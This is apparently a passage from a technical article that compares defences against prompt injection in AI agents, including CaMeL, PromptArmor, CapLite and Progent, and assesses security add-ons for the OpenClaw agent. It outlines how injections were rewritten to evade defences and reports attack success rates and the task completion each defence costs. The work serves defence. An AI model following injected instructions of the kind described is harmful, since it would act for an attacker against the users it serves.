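In November 2026, Chang and colleagues compared CaMeL with several other defences against the same new attacks. They rewrote the injections in 40 AgentDojo cases to stay on the user's topic, depend on a condition, and change the content of an action without adding a new one. All 40 original attacks had failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, even without a defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested.

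With CaMeL, however, the agent completed only 11 of the users' 40 tasks (27.5%). With PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, it completed 36 (90%). Three of the 40 attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and one against CaMeL, a difference too small to show which is more secure. The difference in completed tasks is much clearer. But PromptArmor depends on recognising attacks, so an attacker who adapts to it may succeed more often than the attacks in this test did.

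*CapLite* (2026) reports similar losses across 15 small models. It describes a simpler system whose plan isn't a program, so a small model doesn't have to write code. None of 7,432 attempts succeeded when the injection named the tools to call. But the system completed few tasks, often because the plan left out a necessary action. A plan without code also can't repeat a step for each email or choose between branches.

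The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack.

| Defence | Model | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, published result | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, in the CapLite study | Average of 15 small models | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | Average of 15 small models | 50.2% | 29.0% |
| Progent, in the study by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |

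CaMeL only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks with a strong planning model, but nearly halved it with small ones. The planning model's strength probably explains much of this difference, since it has to write a correct program without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns to complete a reasonable number of tasks. An ordinary agent can work out the format from a tool's output, but CaMeL's planning model needs the format beforehand.

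Some of CaMeL's security may come from agents doing less, since an agent that fails before it sends any email can't send one to an attacker. In the CapLite study, agents protected by CaMeL carried out at least one action that changed something in only 26.2% of the attacked runs.

### What self-hosted projects offer

OpenClaw documents the reader agent but doesn't ship anything like CaMeL by default. In early 2026, NCC Group's *Securing Agentic AI* judged that OpenClaw didn't yet seem to offer a design that resists attacks written in ordinary language. The published reader configuration partly addresses this criticism, but the reader still returns free text.

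Projects that add security to OpenClaw mostly use measures other than separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) examined several of them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw confines the agent and limits its network access, but doesn't separate instructions from data or track values between tools. SafeClaw-R doesn't track data between tools either. IronClaw isolates tools and protects credentials, and otherwise relies mainly on detection, rules and audits.

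Two other projects come closer. *SecureClaw* (2026) is a research design that keeps protected values in separate storage and has a program outside the model recheck each request before carrying it out. mvar-security says its *ClawZero* add-on enforces information-flow control for OpenClaw. The evidence is a demonstration by its own developers, so operators shouldn't rely on the add-on until someone else has tested it.

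Adopting CaMeL in OpenClaw would mean replacing the loop in which the model reads each result before choosing the next tool. Developers would have to describe the output of every tool, including those that come with plugins. The gateway would have to label incoming messages, files and memory, and keep those labels on anything it saves for a later session. If the planning model reads a skill's instructions, the skill's publisher can influence the plan, so the operator would have to treat every installed skill as trusted.

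Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, because he finds security policies hard to think through himself, even after two decades of work on application security. A project's developers could supply sensible defaults for common actions such as sending email, but they can't know which suppliers and colleagues an operator trusts.

The shell is probably the hardest tool to fit into this design. CaMeL's rules work when a tool has separate fields, such as a recipient and a message, but a shell command is a single piece of text that can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified check, based on CaMeL's main idea, on a coding agent that works through shell commands. The check barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper didn't test the full system, which would have replaced the agent's loop. It also found that Progent's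 stricter allowlist reduced the number of useful results by 64–75% on three of the four models measured.

An operator who wants CaMeL's guarantee would therefore have to replace the shell with specific tools, such as one that saves an attachment and another that adds a ledger row. That is reasonable for an agent that only files invoices, but it removes much of the reason to use OpenClaw for someone who installed it because it can improvise with any program on the computer.
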